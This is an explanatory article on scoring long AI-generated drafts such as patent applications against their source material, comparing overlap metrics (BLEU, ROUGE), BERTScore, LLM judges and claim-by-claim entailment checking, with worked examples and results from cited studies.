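# Evaluating long generated documents against their source material instead of a reference text

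## What does it mean to evaluate a draft with or without a reference?

Automatic evaluation uses a program to score text written by a language model. For most of the field's history, researchers have scored a text by comparing it with a human-written reference text. This works tolerably for a translated sentence but much less well for the long professional documents that AI systems now draft, such as patent applications, clinical notes and summaries of court files, because two competent professionals would write quite different documents from the same material. The alternative is to compare the draft with the source material itself.

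A patent application is an example of a long document written from source material. An inventor usually gives a patent attorney an informal disclosure that describes the problem, the core idea and how it works, perhaps with some figures. The attorney turns this into an application with two main parts: the patent claims, which define the legal scope of the protection, and a specification, which explains the invention in detail. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (Jiang, Sun and Goetz, 2026) collects 9,433 pairs of disclosures and granted patents, and tests language models on a portion of them. The disclosures average 1,196 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the granted patents average 11,207 tokens and 19.7 patent claims. Because real disclosures are confidential, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, produced these by rewriting the granted patents in plain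 language. Patent professionals checked 100 of them and found very little invented or missing, with an average score of 9.8 out of 10 on both counts.

For the specifications that GPT-5 wrote from text and figures, Jiang and colleagues report a BLEU score of 2.3, a BERTScore of 81.8 and a grade of 85.1 from a language model acting as judge, each out of 100. BLEU counts the word sequences that a draft shares with the granted patent. BERTScore compares the two texts by the meaning of their words, and the judge graded completeness, clarity and legal style against the same patent. It is hard to tell from these scores whether an attorney could file the application. All three also require the granted patent, which does not exist yet when a real application is being drafted.

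### Source, draft and reference

The source, $x$, is the material on which a draft must rest, here the inventor's disclosure. The draft, $y$, is the generated document. The reference, $r$, is a human-written version of the same document that serves as a model answer, here the granted patent. An evaluator is a function that returns a score, and evaluators differ first of all in which of these texts they take as input. In a notation close to that of Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*:

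- $M(y, r)$ compares the draft with a reference. This is a reference-based metric. Some metrics of this type take the source as a further input.
- $M(x, y)$ compares the draft with its source. This is source-anchored evaluation.
- $M(y)$ takes the draft and nothing else.

The literature calls both $M(x, y)$ and $M(y)$ reference-free, since neither needs $r$, but only $M(x, y)$ can check the draft against its source. Suppose a draft states that a coating cures at 90 °C. If the disclosure gives 90 °C, the statement is correct. If the disclosure gives no temperature, the drafting model invented it. $M(y)$ returns the same score in both cases because $y$ is the same. It might mark down a physically absurd temperature, but it cannot catch a plausible one that the inventor never mentioned. $M(x, y)$ can tell the two cases apart. $M(y, r)$ can do so only if the reference happens to include the temperature.

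*ARGENT* (Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues, 2025) presents an evaluator of the form $M(y)$. Zhang and colleagues damaged real texts, either by changing the grammatical form of words ("I like books" becomes "I like booked") or by shuffling words within a short window. They gave each damaged text a quality score, in one version the share of its words left intact, and trained a small language model to predict that score from the damaged text alone. To test it on clinical reports, they mixed 10 real reports with 90 generated ones and checked how near the top the evaluator ranked the real ones. ARGENT scored 79.3, where a random order gives 50 and a perfect one 100. The method is useful for spotting garbled language, but Zhang and colleagues state that it does not evaluate factual accuracy, so it would not penalize a fluent note for giving the wrong dose.

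Terms vary in this literature, and some writers use "reference" for the source, so a reader should check which text a paper means by it. Yoo and Pan (2026), in *Pat-DEVAL*, come close to this by using $R$ for their source, the academic paper against which they check a generated patent description. Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, note that summarisation researchers use "models", "gold standards" and "references" interchangeably. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, call the draft or candidate the hypothesis, $h$, and everything else that an evaluator uses, apart from the reference, the context, $c$. The context is usually the source, though some dialogue metrics also use later turns of the conversation, which the generating model never had.

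### Support, coverage and fitness for purpose

Support, which many papers call faithfulness or groundedness, is the degree to which the draft's statements follow from the source. Coverage is the degree to which the draft includes what it should from the source. Fitness for purpose depends on everything else the draft needs: the right structure, clarity, and compliance with the legal or clinical requirements for that type of document. A draft can have any one of these without the other two.

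- Support alone: two sentences copied from the disclosure, with nearly everything else missing and no patent claims.
- Coverage alone: a rambling memo that mentions every part and variant the inventor described, along with test results that nobody ever obtained.
- Fitness alone: an impeccable application for some other invention.

A draft can be supported by its source even if some of its sentences have no counterpart there. Shea and Yu (2025) point out in *AutoSpec*, their work on drafting patent specifications automatically, that a specification has to explain the claims at length and bring in outside concepts that a reader needs. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, the granted patents are more than nine times as long as the disclosures. An evaluator therefore has to accept a paragraph on how heat exchangers work in general, but reject one that wrongly describes the invention as having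 a heat exchanger.

Published scoring schemes do not always score the three properties separately. Yoo and Pan grade patent descriptions from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. "Technical content fidelity" drops when the draft distorts or omits source material, so a low mark may mean poor support or poor coverage. "Data precision" concerns exact numbers, numerals and formulas. "Structural coverage", despite its name, assesses fitness, because it checks whether the mandatory sections are present. "Legal-professional compliance" mainly assesses whether a skilled person could reproduce the invention from the text, as patent law requires. The overall score is the plain average, so a description with three fives and a one for legal compliance, the mark for a fatal failure, averages 4. Yoo and Pan acknowledge that legal validity is often yes or no, and chose the average to reflect overall quality. The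 four separate marks are more useful to someone deciding whether to file.

### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap metrics: they count the words or word sequences that a draft shares with a reference. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. Let $c_y(g)$ and $c_r(g)$ be the number of times that the n-gram $g$ occurs in the draft and in the reference. The clipped precision for length $n$ is

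$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_y(g),\, c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_y(g)}$$

where the sums run over the distinct n-grams of the draft. The minimum does the clipping. Without it, the draft "the the the the" would get full marks for single words against any reference that contains "the". With it, a reference that has the word once gives the draft 1/4. BLEU then combines the precisions for lengths one to four:

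$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-|r|/|y|}\big)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor is the brevity penalty. Precision alone would favour a draft containing only one phrase likely to match the reference, so BLEU lowers the scores of drafts shorter than their reference. If a draft is half as long, BLEU multiplies its score by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37. Standard BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so the result describes a system more than any single text.

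Precision divides by the length of the draft; recall divides by the length of the reference. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, chose recall for a family of summarisation metrics, at a time when even a simple manual evaluation of the systems at the field's yearly competition would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-1 uses single words:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_y(g),\, c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_r(g)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,p_1 R_1}{p_1 + R_1}$$

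Lin's ROUGE-1 is the recall $R_1$. Later papers usually report $F_1$, which balances recall against precision. ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For two sentences whose longest common subsequence has $\ell$ words,

$$R_L = \frac{\ell}{|r|}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\ell}{|y|}, \qquad F_L = \frac{2\,P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L}$$

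Lin gives an example with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of four words with it, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75 for both. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which has three words for the first candidate and two for the second, so their scores are 0.75 and 0.5. ROUGE-L is therefore sensitive to word order, although 0.5 is still a high score for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

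Overlap metrics give no credit for paraphrase. A different Zhang and team, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that against "people like foreign cars" BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore therefore represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers that a language model computes from the token and its surroundings, so that words with similar meanings in context get similar vectors. With all vectors scaled to length one,

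$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\, \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been paired. The developers tested it on short texts, the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Raw scores tend to bunch together, and the developers offer a rescaling that uses random pairs of sentences to set the zero point. In the patent data, for example, every system's specifications scored between 81.5 and 82.3, while the judge's overall grades ranged from 66.8 to 85.4.

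### Entailment models and LLM judges

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the source and a single checkable statement from the draft, it can therefore predict whether the source supports the statement. (Researchers call such a statement a claim, which is unrelated to a patent claim.) An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare texts, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) treats the criteria as a separate component of evaluation, alongside the context, the reference and the generated text. BLEU's formula fixes the criteria, whereas the user of an LLM judge can rewrite them for each task. The user also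 chooses the judge's inputs, so an LLM judge can work with or without a reference. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge the granted patent as a reference, while Yoo and Pan gave theirs the source.

### Measuring agreement with people

Meta-evaluation, the testing of an evaluator, usually means comparing its scores with those of human experts. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, measures only how well the two sets agree on the order of the items. Cohen's kappa applies to verdicts such as pass and fail, and equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is common. Two raters who each pass 90% of drafts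 at random will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa is 0.

It also matters whether the correlation is calculated across systems or individual documents. Louis and Nenkova (2013) correlate scores across 53 summarisation systems that each summarised the same 44 sets of news stories. Averaging over many summaries cancels much of the error, so an evaluator can rank systems almost perfectly and still be unreliable on a single draft. Yoo and Pan's main figure, a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with patent professionals, comes from 146 individual descriptions, which is a harder test.

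### From overlap counts to LLM judges

The idea of scoring a text against its source is older than BLEU. In 2000 Donaway, Drummey and Mather proposed judging a summary by its similarity to the original document. In 2003 Radev and Tam replaced documents in a search engine with their summaries and measured how much the search rankings changed. Neither proposal caught on, and nobody checked either against human ratings, partly because few such ratings existed. Meanwhile, BLEU became the standard in translation and ROUGE in summarisation.

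Louis and Nenkova (2009), in *Automatically Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization without Human Models*, ran that check on source-based scoring. Their best measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word in the same proportion and grows as the proportions differ. Its correlation was 0.88 with pyramid scores, a manual method that gives more weight to content that several human summarisers included, and 0.73 with direct human grades for content and writing together. In the 2013 study, their best method without any human summary reached 0.93, against 0.94 for a version of ROUGE with four human summaries per input. These results are impressive for such simple methods, but the summaries had at most 100 words. Word proportions also measure coverage much better than support, since "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" have identical word counts.

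Later methods are meant to assess what the sentences state. From 2019, researchers used question answering, in which a program generates questions, answers them separately from the source and the summary, and compares the answers. Scialom and colleagues generated the questions from the source, Wang and colleagues in 2020 generated them from the summary, and QuestEval in 2021 used both, which in effect tests coverage and support together. Researchers began using entailment models for the same purpose in roughly the same years. GPTScore and G-Eval followed in 2023. GPTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, and G-Eval has a model reason in steps before grading.

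Ito and colleagues group reference-free metrics by what they use as a proxy for quality. Some are trained on human judgements, such as the translation metric COMET-QE, which depends on the large sets of human scores that translation competitions produce every year. Others are trained on artificial judgements, for instance by treating a human text as good and a damaged copy as bad, much as ARGENT does. Many measure how closely the output corresponds to its source, through embeddings, question answering, entailment, a comparison of key expressions, or translation back into the original language. Another group, which the survey calls "peer evaluation", uses one generation model to assess another and includes LLM judges. A separate group assesses only the output, for fluency, coherence or repetition.

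Correspondence methods are the natural place to start for drafts that must stay true to a source. Ito and colleagues note that these methods don't measure verbosity, repetition, incoherence, or the quality of any new material the writer must add. A patent specification contains a lot of new material, so a correspondence check needs another method alongside it.

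## Why do overlap scores fail when many different drafts are valid?

Overlap metrics measure how closely a draft resembles one particular text, so a good draft loses points wherever its writer made a different but equally valid choice. For example, if the reference is "The valve closes when pressure exceeds 3 bar", a draft that copies the sentence but gets the number wrong can score higher than one that rewords it correctly.

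| Draft | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Once pressure rises above 3 bar, the valve shuts" | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |
| "The valve closes when pressure exceeds 8 bar" | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.71 |

The rewording has nine words, and five of them ("the", "valve", "pressure", "3" and "bar") also occur in the eight-word reference. Precision is therefore 5/9 and recall 5/8, which gives an F1 of 0.59. ROUGE-L is lower because the rewording puts the condition first, so only "pressure", "3" and "bar" come in the same order in both sentences. Basic BLEU is zero because the sentences share no three-word sequence. The wrong copy matches seven of the eight words, all in order. An engineer would care most about the word that doesn't match, but these metrics give every word the same weight.

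Valid drafts of a whole document differ in which content they select, how they order it, and what they add from outside the source, as well as in wording.

### Differences in wording

Embedding similarity partly solves the wording problem. BERTScore can match "shuts" with "closes" and "rises above" with "exceeds", so it penalizes the correct rewording much less than ROUGE does. But closeness in meaning is a poor guide to whether swapping one word for another makes a sentence false. Numbers occur in similar contexts, so "8" probably gets a vector close to that of "3", and the wrong copy would still score near the top.

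BERTScore becomes less sensitive as the reference gets longer, because each token has more candidates for its closest match. In a 9,500-token specification of the same invention, almost any technical word will have a close match, even if the two words come from unrelated statements. This is probably one reason why BERTScores for long patent drafts are close together.

In *AutoSpec*, Shea and Yu used two other embedding models, both trained on patents, to compare whole specifications. These models accept at most 512 tokens, so Shea and Yu cut each specification into chunks, computed a vector for each chunk and averaged the vectors. The order of the chunks doesn't affect the average, so the method tolerates some reordering. Averaging also dilutes details, because a wrong number affects only one of the about 26 chunks in a 13,500-token specification.

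The drafting systems' average similarities ranged from 0.821 to 0.879 with one model and from 0.925 to 0.950 with the other. GPT-4o, writing section by section, ranked second with both, although its drafts averaged 34 instances of what attorneys call patent profanity. These are words such as "crucial" and "critical", which can narrow a patent's legal scope, and direct references to numbered patent claims.

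The similarity scores gave the same overall order of three systems as the attorneys' rankings. Two attorneys ranked drafts for 25 patents by how useful they were as first drafts. AutoSpec's drafts beat GPT-4o's in 52% of cases and lost in 28%, and they beat those from Patentformer, an earlier method, in 80% and lost in 12%. However, three systems are too few to validate a metric, and the attorneys agreed only slightly on the five patents they both rated (Kendall correlation of 0.15).

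### Differences in selection and order

People who summarise the same text rarely pick the same content. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences. Of these, an average of 5.4 were highlighted by at least one of five annotators, but only 0.6 by three or more and 0.03 by all five. These counts imply that any two annotators shared about 23% of their highlighted sentences. The figure was about 45% for other annotators, whose summaries had to answer three given questions about the article. A clearer brief therefore increased agreement, but more than half of the selection still differed.

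Human summaries get low overlap scores when compared with one another. *References Matter* (2025) tests this on three sets of texts, using each human summary of a text as the draft and the others as references. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100. In one set, which has 11 human summaries for every news article, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. The outputs of 20 summarization systems for an article typically spanned less than 20 points. The two ranges were calculated with slightly different references, but they suggest that the choice of human writer can affect the score more than the choice of system.

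Writers differ more over which facts to include when the source is longer. If two writers each pick $k$ facts at random out of $n$, they will have $k^2/n$ facts in common on average. If each picks ten, they will share an average of five facts when the source contains 20, but only half a fact when it contains 200. Real writers agree more than random selection predicts because some facts are plainly essential, but a longer source still gives them more room to differ.

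Order has a similar effect. If ROUGE-L treats a whole document as one sequence of words, it counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts. When two documents contain the same $n$ paragraphs in random orders, the largest set of paragraphs that keeps the same order in both grows roughly as $2\sqrt{n}$. It averages 2.4 paragraphs out of 4, but fewer than 20 out of 100. Patents follow a conventional sequence of sections, which limits this effect, but an attorney can still describe the different versions of an invention in almost any order.

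### Material from outside the source

A reference may also contain information that the drafting system could not have known. The specifications that *AutoSpec* is designed to produce average about 13,500 tokens, and attorneys write them mainly from about 1,300 tokens of patent claims. The rest of a specification includes explanation, background and examples, and another attorney would supply different ones. The more a document expands on its source, the larger the share of the reference that is made up of such additions.

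A draft should sometimes leave this material out. Suppose the reference also says that the valve's spring is stainless steel, but the disclosure never mentions the spring's material. A draft that invents this detail gets higher recall than one that omits it. An overlap metric therefore rewards a lucky guess over faithfulness to the disclosure, even if the reference contains no errors.

### Overlap and quality in patent drafts

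The patents in Jiang and colleagues' Dis2Pat dataset are so much longer than their disclosures that they leave room for all of these differences. If anything, the dataset understates how much material comes from outside the disclosure, because its disclosures were rewritten from granted patents and contain nearly all the technical content, whereas real inventors' notes are often incomplete.

BERTScore gives nearly the same scores to specifications that different models drafted from these disclosures, even where the LLM judge rates them very differently. The specifications that Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-72B wrote from text alone both have a BERTScore of 81.6, but the judge gave them 68.8 and 81.1.

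Word overlap varies more, but partly for reasons unrelated to quality. GPT-4o's specifications have a ROUGE-1 of 12.3 and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision's have 27.3, yet the judge scored GPT-4o's higher, 71.2 to 66.8. Brevity alone can produce a ROUGE-1 as low as GPT-4o's. The average specification has 9,477 tokens, so a 1,000-token draft can't reach a ROUGE-1 F1 above 0.19 even if all its words are in the reference.

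Jiang and colleagues also built a drafting system of their own, Patent-MAF, from open models that a law firm can run on its own computers. A manager model organises the disclosure, separate models draft the patent claims and the specification, and a polisher makes the two consistent. Because patent claims have to follow a strict style, the team trained the model that drafts them on the claims of granted patents. The results for patent claims, with every system working from text alone, include the following:

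| System | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent-MAF | 21.1 | 55.2 | 32.3 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with claim training | 19.1 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 | 53.8 | 26.8 | 83.8 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.5 | 48.0 | 25.3 | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 82.4 | 70.7 |

Patent-MAF beats GPT-5 on every similarity score, but GPT-5's judge score is more than four points higher. Training on granted claims may explain much of this disagreement. The training raised Qwen3-32B's scores slightly above GPT-5's on BLEU and ROUGE-1, and clearly above them on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but its judge score was still almost seven points lower than GPT-5's. A model that has learned the phrasing of granted claims will match more of their words whether or not it captures the invention better.

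Patent experts then compared the systems' drafts in pairs on 60 test cases. They more often preferred GPT-5's drafts to Patent-MAF's on completeness, clarity and legality. The two systems were even on consistency between the patent claims and the specification.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The LLM judge graded each draft by comparing it with the granted patent, so it's hardly independent of the reference. The experts also had the granted patent as their model of quality. They concentrated on the first independent patent claim and selected parts of the specification, one licensed attorney's verdicts decided the results, and ties were common. Their preference doesn't directly refute the overlap scores for the claims, because they judged claims and specification together, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead in overlap on specifications when it could see the figures. But comparing drafts with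 the granted patent should if anything favour those that resemble it, and both the judge and the experts still leaned towards GPT-5.

### Trivial answers and weak correlations

A respectable overlap score can mean little for long answers to open questions. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then compared the system's ROUGE-L score with the scores of answers that made no attempt to address the question.

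| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The new system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |

Repeating the question earned a higher overlap score than both earlier systems, since a good answer usually mentions the things the question asks about. The new system also scored higher than the human answers, but when Krishna and colleagues showed people both, 68% of the verdicts favoured the human answer and 14% the system's. The human score may be a little too low because Reddit users can read earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Even so, an answer that says nothing and one that people like get very similar scores. Krishna and colleagues attribute this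 to the length of the answers and the wide range of acceptable ones. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, often built on different analogies.

Lin validated ROUGE on data from the summarisation competitions of the early 2000s, but in 2010 Liu and Liu found that it correlated only weakly with human judgement on summaries of meetings. Kryściński and colleagues repeated the test on the neural systems of the late 2010s, using summaries of 100 news articles by 13 systems. Five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. Across individual summaries, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and these ratings was between 0.06 and 0.08. When they compared rankings of the systems instead, the Kendall correlation was still below 0.3. They also found factual inconsistencies, which ROUGE does not measure, in 60 of 200 generated summaries.

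For individual patent descriptions, Yoo and Pan report correlations with expert ratings of 0.07 for BLEU, 0.09 for ROUGE-L and 0.23 for BERTScore. These figures are far below the 0.94 that Louis and Nenkova obtained for ROUGE, partly because Louis and Nenkova compared system averages rather than individual texts. ROUGE has nevertheless remained the default. *References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% used it.

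### Would more references help?

Collecting several references and scoring each draft against its best match can raise the score of a correct rewording, but a wrong draft can still score higher. In the valve example, a second reference might read "If pressure goes above 3 bar, the valve shuts". The correct rewording now shares seven of its nine words with a reference, all in the same order, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both rise to 0.78. The wrong copy still scores 0.875 against the first reference.

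A complete set of references would fix this. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to build one for translation. Their annotators listed interchangeable phrases for each part of a sentence, and software combined them into a network in which every path is a full translation. For the valve sentence, one could allow two verbs for closing, three words for "when", three ways of saying "exceeds" and either order of the clauses, which already gives $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ versions. If $N$ is the set of all paths, the score is, in essence, the smallest number of edits that turns the draft $y$ into one of them, divided by that path's length:

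$$\mathrm{HyTER}(y) = \min_{r \in N} \frac{\mathrm{edits}(y, r)}{|r|}$$

The correct rewording now scores better than the wrong copy. The rewording is one of the 36 versions, so it gets 0, a perfect score, while the wrong copy needs one edit in eight words and gets 0.125.

The difficulty is the number of valid versions a text can have. Dreyer and Marcu used 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences with an average length of 24 words. After they combined all the annotators' work, the median network contained about 200 billion English translations for an Arabic sentence and 850 billion for a Chinese one. A few were ungrammatical, but most of those the team checked were fine.

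Even these networks were incomplete. When the team compared them with independent translations by other people, the average edit distance to the nearest path was 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits involved small differences such as an optional "the", an obvious synonym that nobody had entered, or a different spelling.

Each annotator needed 2 to 2.5 hours per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators. A patent specification might have 300 sentences of this length, so a network for one specification would take more than 1,000 hours. The network would also cover only differences in wording, since every path through it expresses the same content.

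A few extra references are easier to collect, but results are mixed on whether they help. Dreyer and Marcu compared BLEU with the number of edits a human editor needed to correct each translation. In their data, going from one reference to four raised the correlation for single sentences from 0.51 to 0.68 for Arabic and from 0.46 to 0.61 for Chinese.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found no such gain for stronger systems. They took the 22 systems that entered a 2019 English–German translation competition and commissioned new references. The Kendall correlation between BLEU and human rankings of the systems was 0.72 with the original reference, 0.76 with a second professional translation in its place, and 0.75 with both. They attribute this to translators' tendency to follow the structure of the source sentence, so a second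 translation has the same bias as the first and adds little variety.

Freitag and colleagues got a better result by changing the reference. Linguists paraphrased the original translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning, and with this single paraphrase as the reference, BLEU's correlation with human ratings reached 0.79. The difference matters most among the best systems. Facebook's system, which came first in the human ratings, had only the sixth-highest BLEU score of the top seven with the original reference, but the highest with the paraphrase. The four-token sequences that most often matched the standard references were stock phrases, such as the German for ", he said." Those that most often matched the paraphrases were informative, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Combining all four references lowered the correlation to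 0.75, because the standard translations supplied most of the matches.

For summaries, Kryściński and colleagues (2019) found that overlap scores mostly correlated less with human ratings when there were five or ten references instead of one. *References Matter* reports the opposite for systems from the same period, using extra reference summaries from the same crowdsourcing project. One likely reason is that its ratings came from experts, while the 2019 ratings came from ordinary English speakers and may have been too noisy to show an improvement.

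But the benefit disappeared with newer models. On 48 texts from 12 genres, summarised by four LLMs, the scores correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings, and adding references left the correlations unchanged or slightly lower. More references did generally make system rankings more stable. With a single reference, replacing one human summary with another equally plausible one often led to a quite different ranking under BLEU or ROUGE. On the news articles, the best-match version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one.

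Using several references is unlikely to help much with patents. Attorneys don't normally draft a second application for the same invention just to provide another reference. Paraphrasing the granted patent would be easier, but the paraphrase would keep the patent's selection of content and everything the first attorney added.

### Where overlap scores still work

Overlap metrics work best when there are few valid outputs. *References Matter* tested metrics including BLEU and ROUGE on several datasets, one of which consists of news summaries of at most 75 characters. On that dataset, every metric ranked systems in much the same order whichever human summaries served as references, with average correlations above 0.7. This is probably because such short summaries leave little room for variation.

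Overlap scores can also separate systems that differ widely in quality. Across all 22 translation systems, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and human rankings was 0.88, even with the original reference. Freitag and colleagues point out that a metric that can tell the best systems from the worst will get a high correlation even if it can't order the best ones. The same pattern appears in the table of patent claims, where GPT-4o comes last on every measure.

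The strongest recent evidence in favour of overlap scores comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested BLEU on about 900 general requests to chatbots. For each request, a user had compared two answers, and other LLMs wrote reference answers. With five references, the user preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the user's preference in 65.1%. Two reward models, which are large models trained to predict human preferences, agreed with users only a few percentage points more often than BLEU did.

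This result depended on good references of the right length. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. Agreement also fell as references and answers differed more in length, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that in longer texts the many unmatched word sequences outweigh the useful ones. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where one result can be written in many forms. A patent specification is much longer than a typical chatbot answer and can differ from its reference in far more ways, so the 74.2% is unlikely to hold for patents.

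Overlap metrics also have practical advantages. BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than the smaller of the two reward models, and it returns the same score every time for the same texts and settings. If a draft describes itself as thorough and legally sound, its BLEU score doesn't rise unless the reference contains the same words, but an LLM judge's rating might. Chang and colleagues trained models to maximise BLEU. Two of the paper's co-authors compared the outputs blind with those of a model trained with a reward model, and rated them at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

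A team that already has references can therefore use overlap scores as a quick check for possible faults. A BLEU score of 1.0 for GPT-4o's patent claims, when other systems score between 9 and 21, is a good reason to open the drafts and look for a fault. The difference between GPT-5's 19.0 and Patent-MAF's 21.1 doesn't justify choosing Patent-MAF.

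## How is a draft checked against its source, statement by statement?

The usual way to check a draft against its source is to break the draft into claims and test each one, so that a wrong dose or an invented test result appears as a failed claim that a reviewer can look up. Researchers call this "decompose-then-verify". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets it out as a chain of modules for splitting, retrieval, verification and aggregation. There the retrieval module searches Wikipedia or the web, but for a draft it searches the source. With a step that makes each claim understandable alone, the pipeline is:

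1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the sentences around it.
3. Retrieve the passages of the source that bear on it.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole draft.

A mistake in an early step can produce a wrong verdict even if every later step works perfectly.

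### Splitting the draft into claims

A sentence can be partly right, and a single verdict on the whole sentence won't identify the error. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary sentence that says some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence makes four claims, two about the airlines' view and two about the experts'. In the interview being summarized, the expert accepts the airlines' point about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The claim that experts disagree about weather is therefore wrong, and the other three are correct.

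In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split each sentence into claims separately. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because dropping one changes the claim. It doesn't see the source at this stage, so it can't adjust a claim to fit the source. Splitting sentence by sentence also keeps each claim linked to its place in the text. When the model instead read the whole answer before listing the claims, overall accuracy was about the same, but the researchers could no longer highlight the faulty sentence.

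A language model may also silently correct an implausible statement while copying it, and the evaluator would then miss the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a system that prompts the model to copy every claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims from a text, so a user would have to split a long document into short pieces.

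Splitting a draft into individual claims means running many checks. According to *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words in an earlier study contained 26 to 41 claims each, so checking every claim against five documents took 130 to 205 checks. At that rate, a 7,000-word patent specification would need around 9,000 checks. The MiniCheck models learn to check all the facts in a sentence at once, and they matched GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets without splitting sentences into claims.

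### Making each claim understandable alone

An evaluator can't check "It closes when pressure exceeds 3 bar" without knowing what "it" is. A rewriting step called decontextualization replaces the pronoun with the noun it refers to. If the rewriting model picks the wrong noun, say the inlet instead of the relief valve, the evaluator checks a statement that isn't in the draft. This often causes a false alarm, but it can also hide an error if the source happens to support the misread version. A statement can also omit the noun entirely, such as "increased to 40 mg" in a clinical note, where the drug name may be several lines earlier.

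HallDetect's prompt requires sentences that stand alone and are also exact copies, but a sentence can't be both if it has a pronoun that refers to a noun in another sentence. Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as the main bottleneck of their pipeline. When a pronoun is separated from its noun, the verifier may report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

### Finding the relevant passages

A verifier given the whole source and the whole draft at once can miss unsupported statements. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traces this problem in the entailment models of the time to their training, which was mostly on pairs of single sentences. In one example, a model gave a 91% probability that a short article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the same model compared the texts one pair of sentences at a time, the highest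 probability for the third sentence was 4%. Many verifiers also accept only a limited number of tokens and ignore the rest of a long source.

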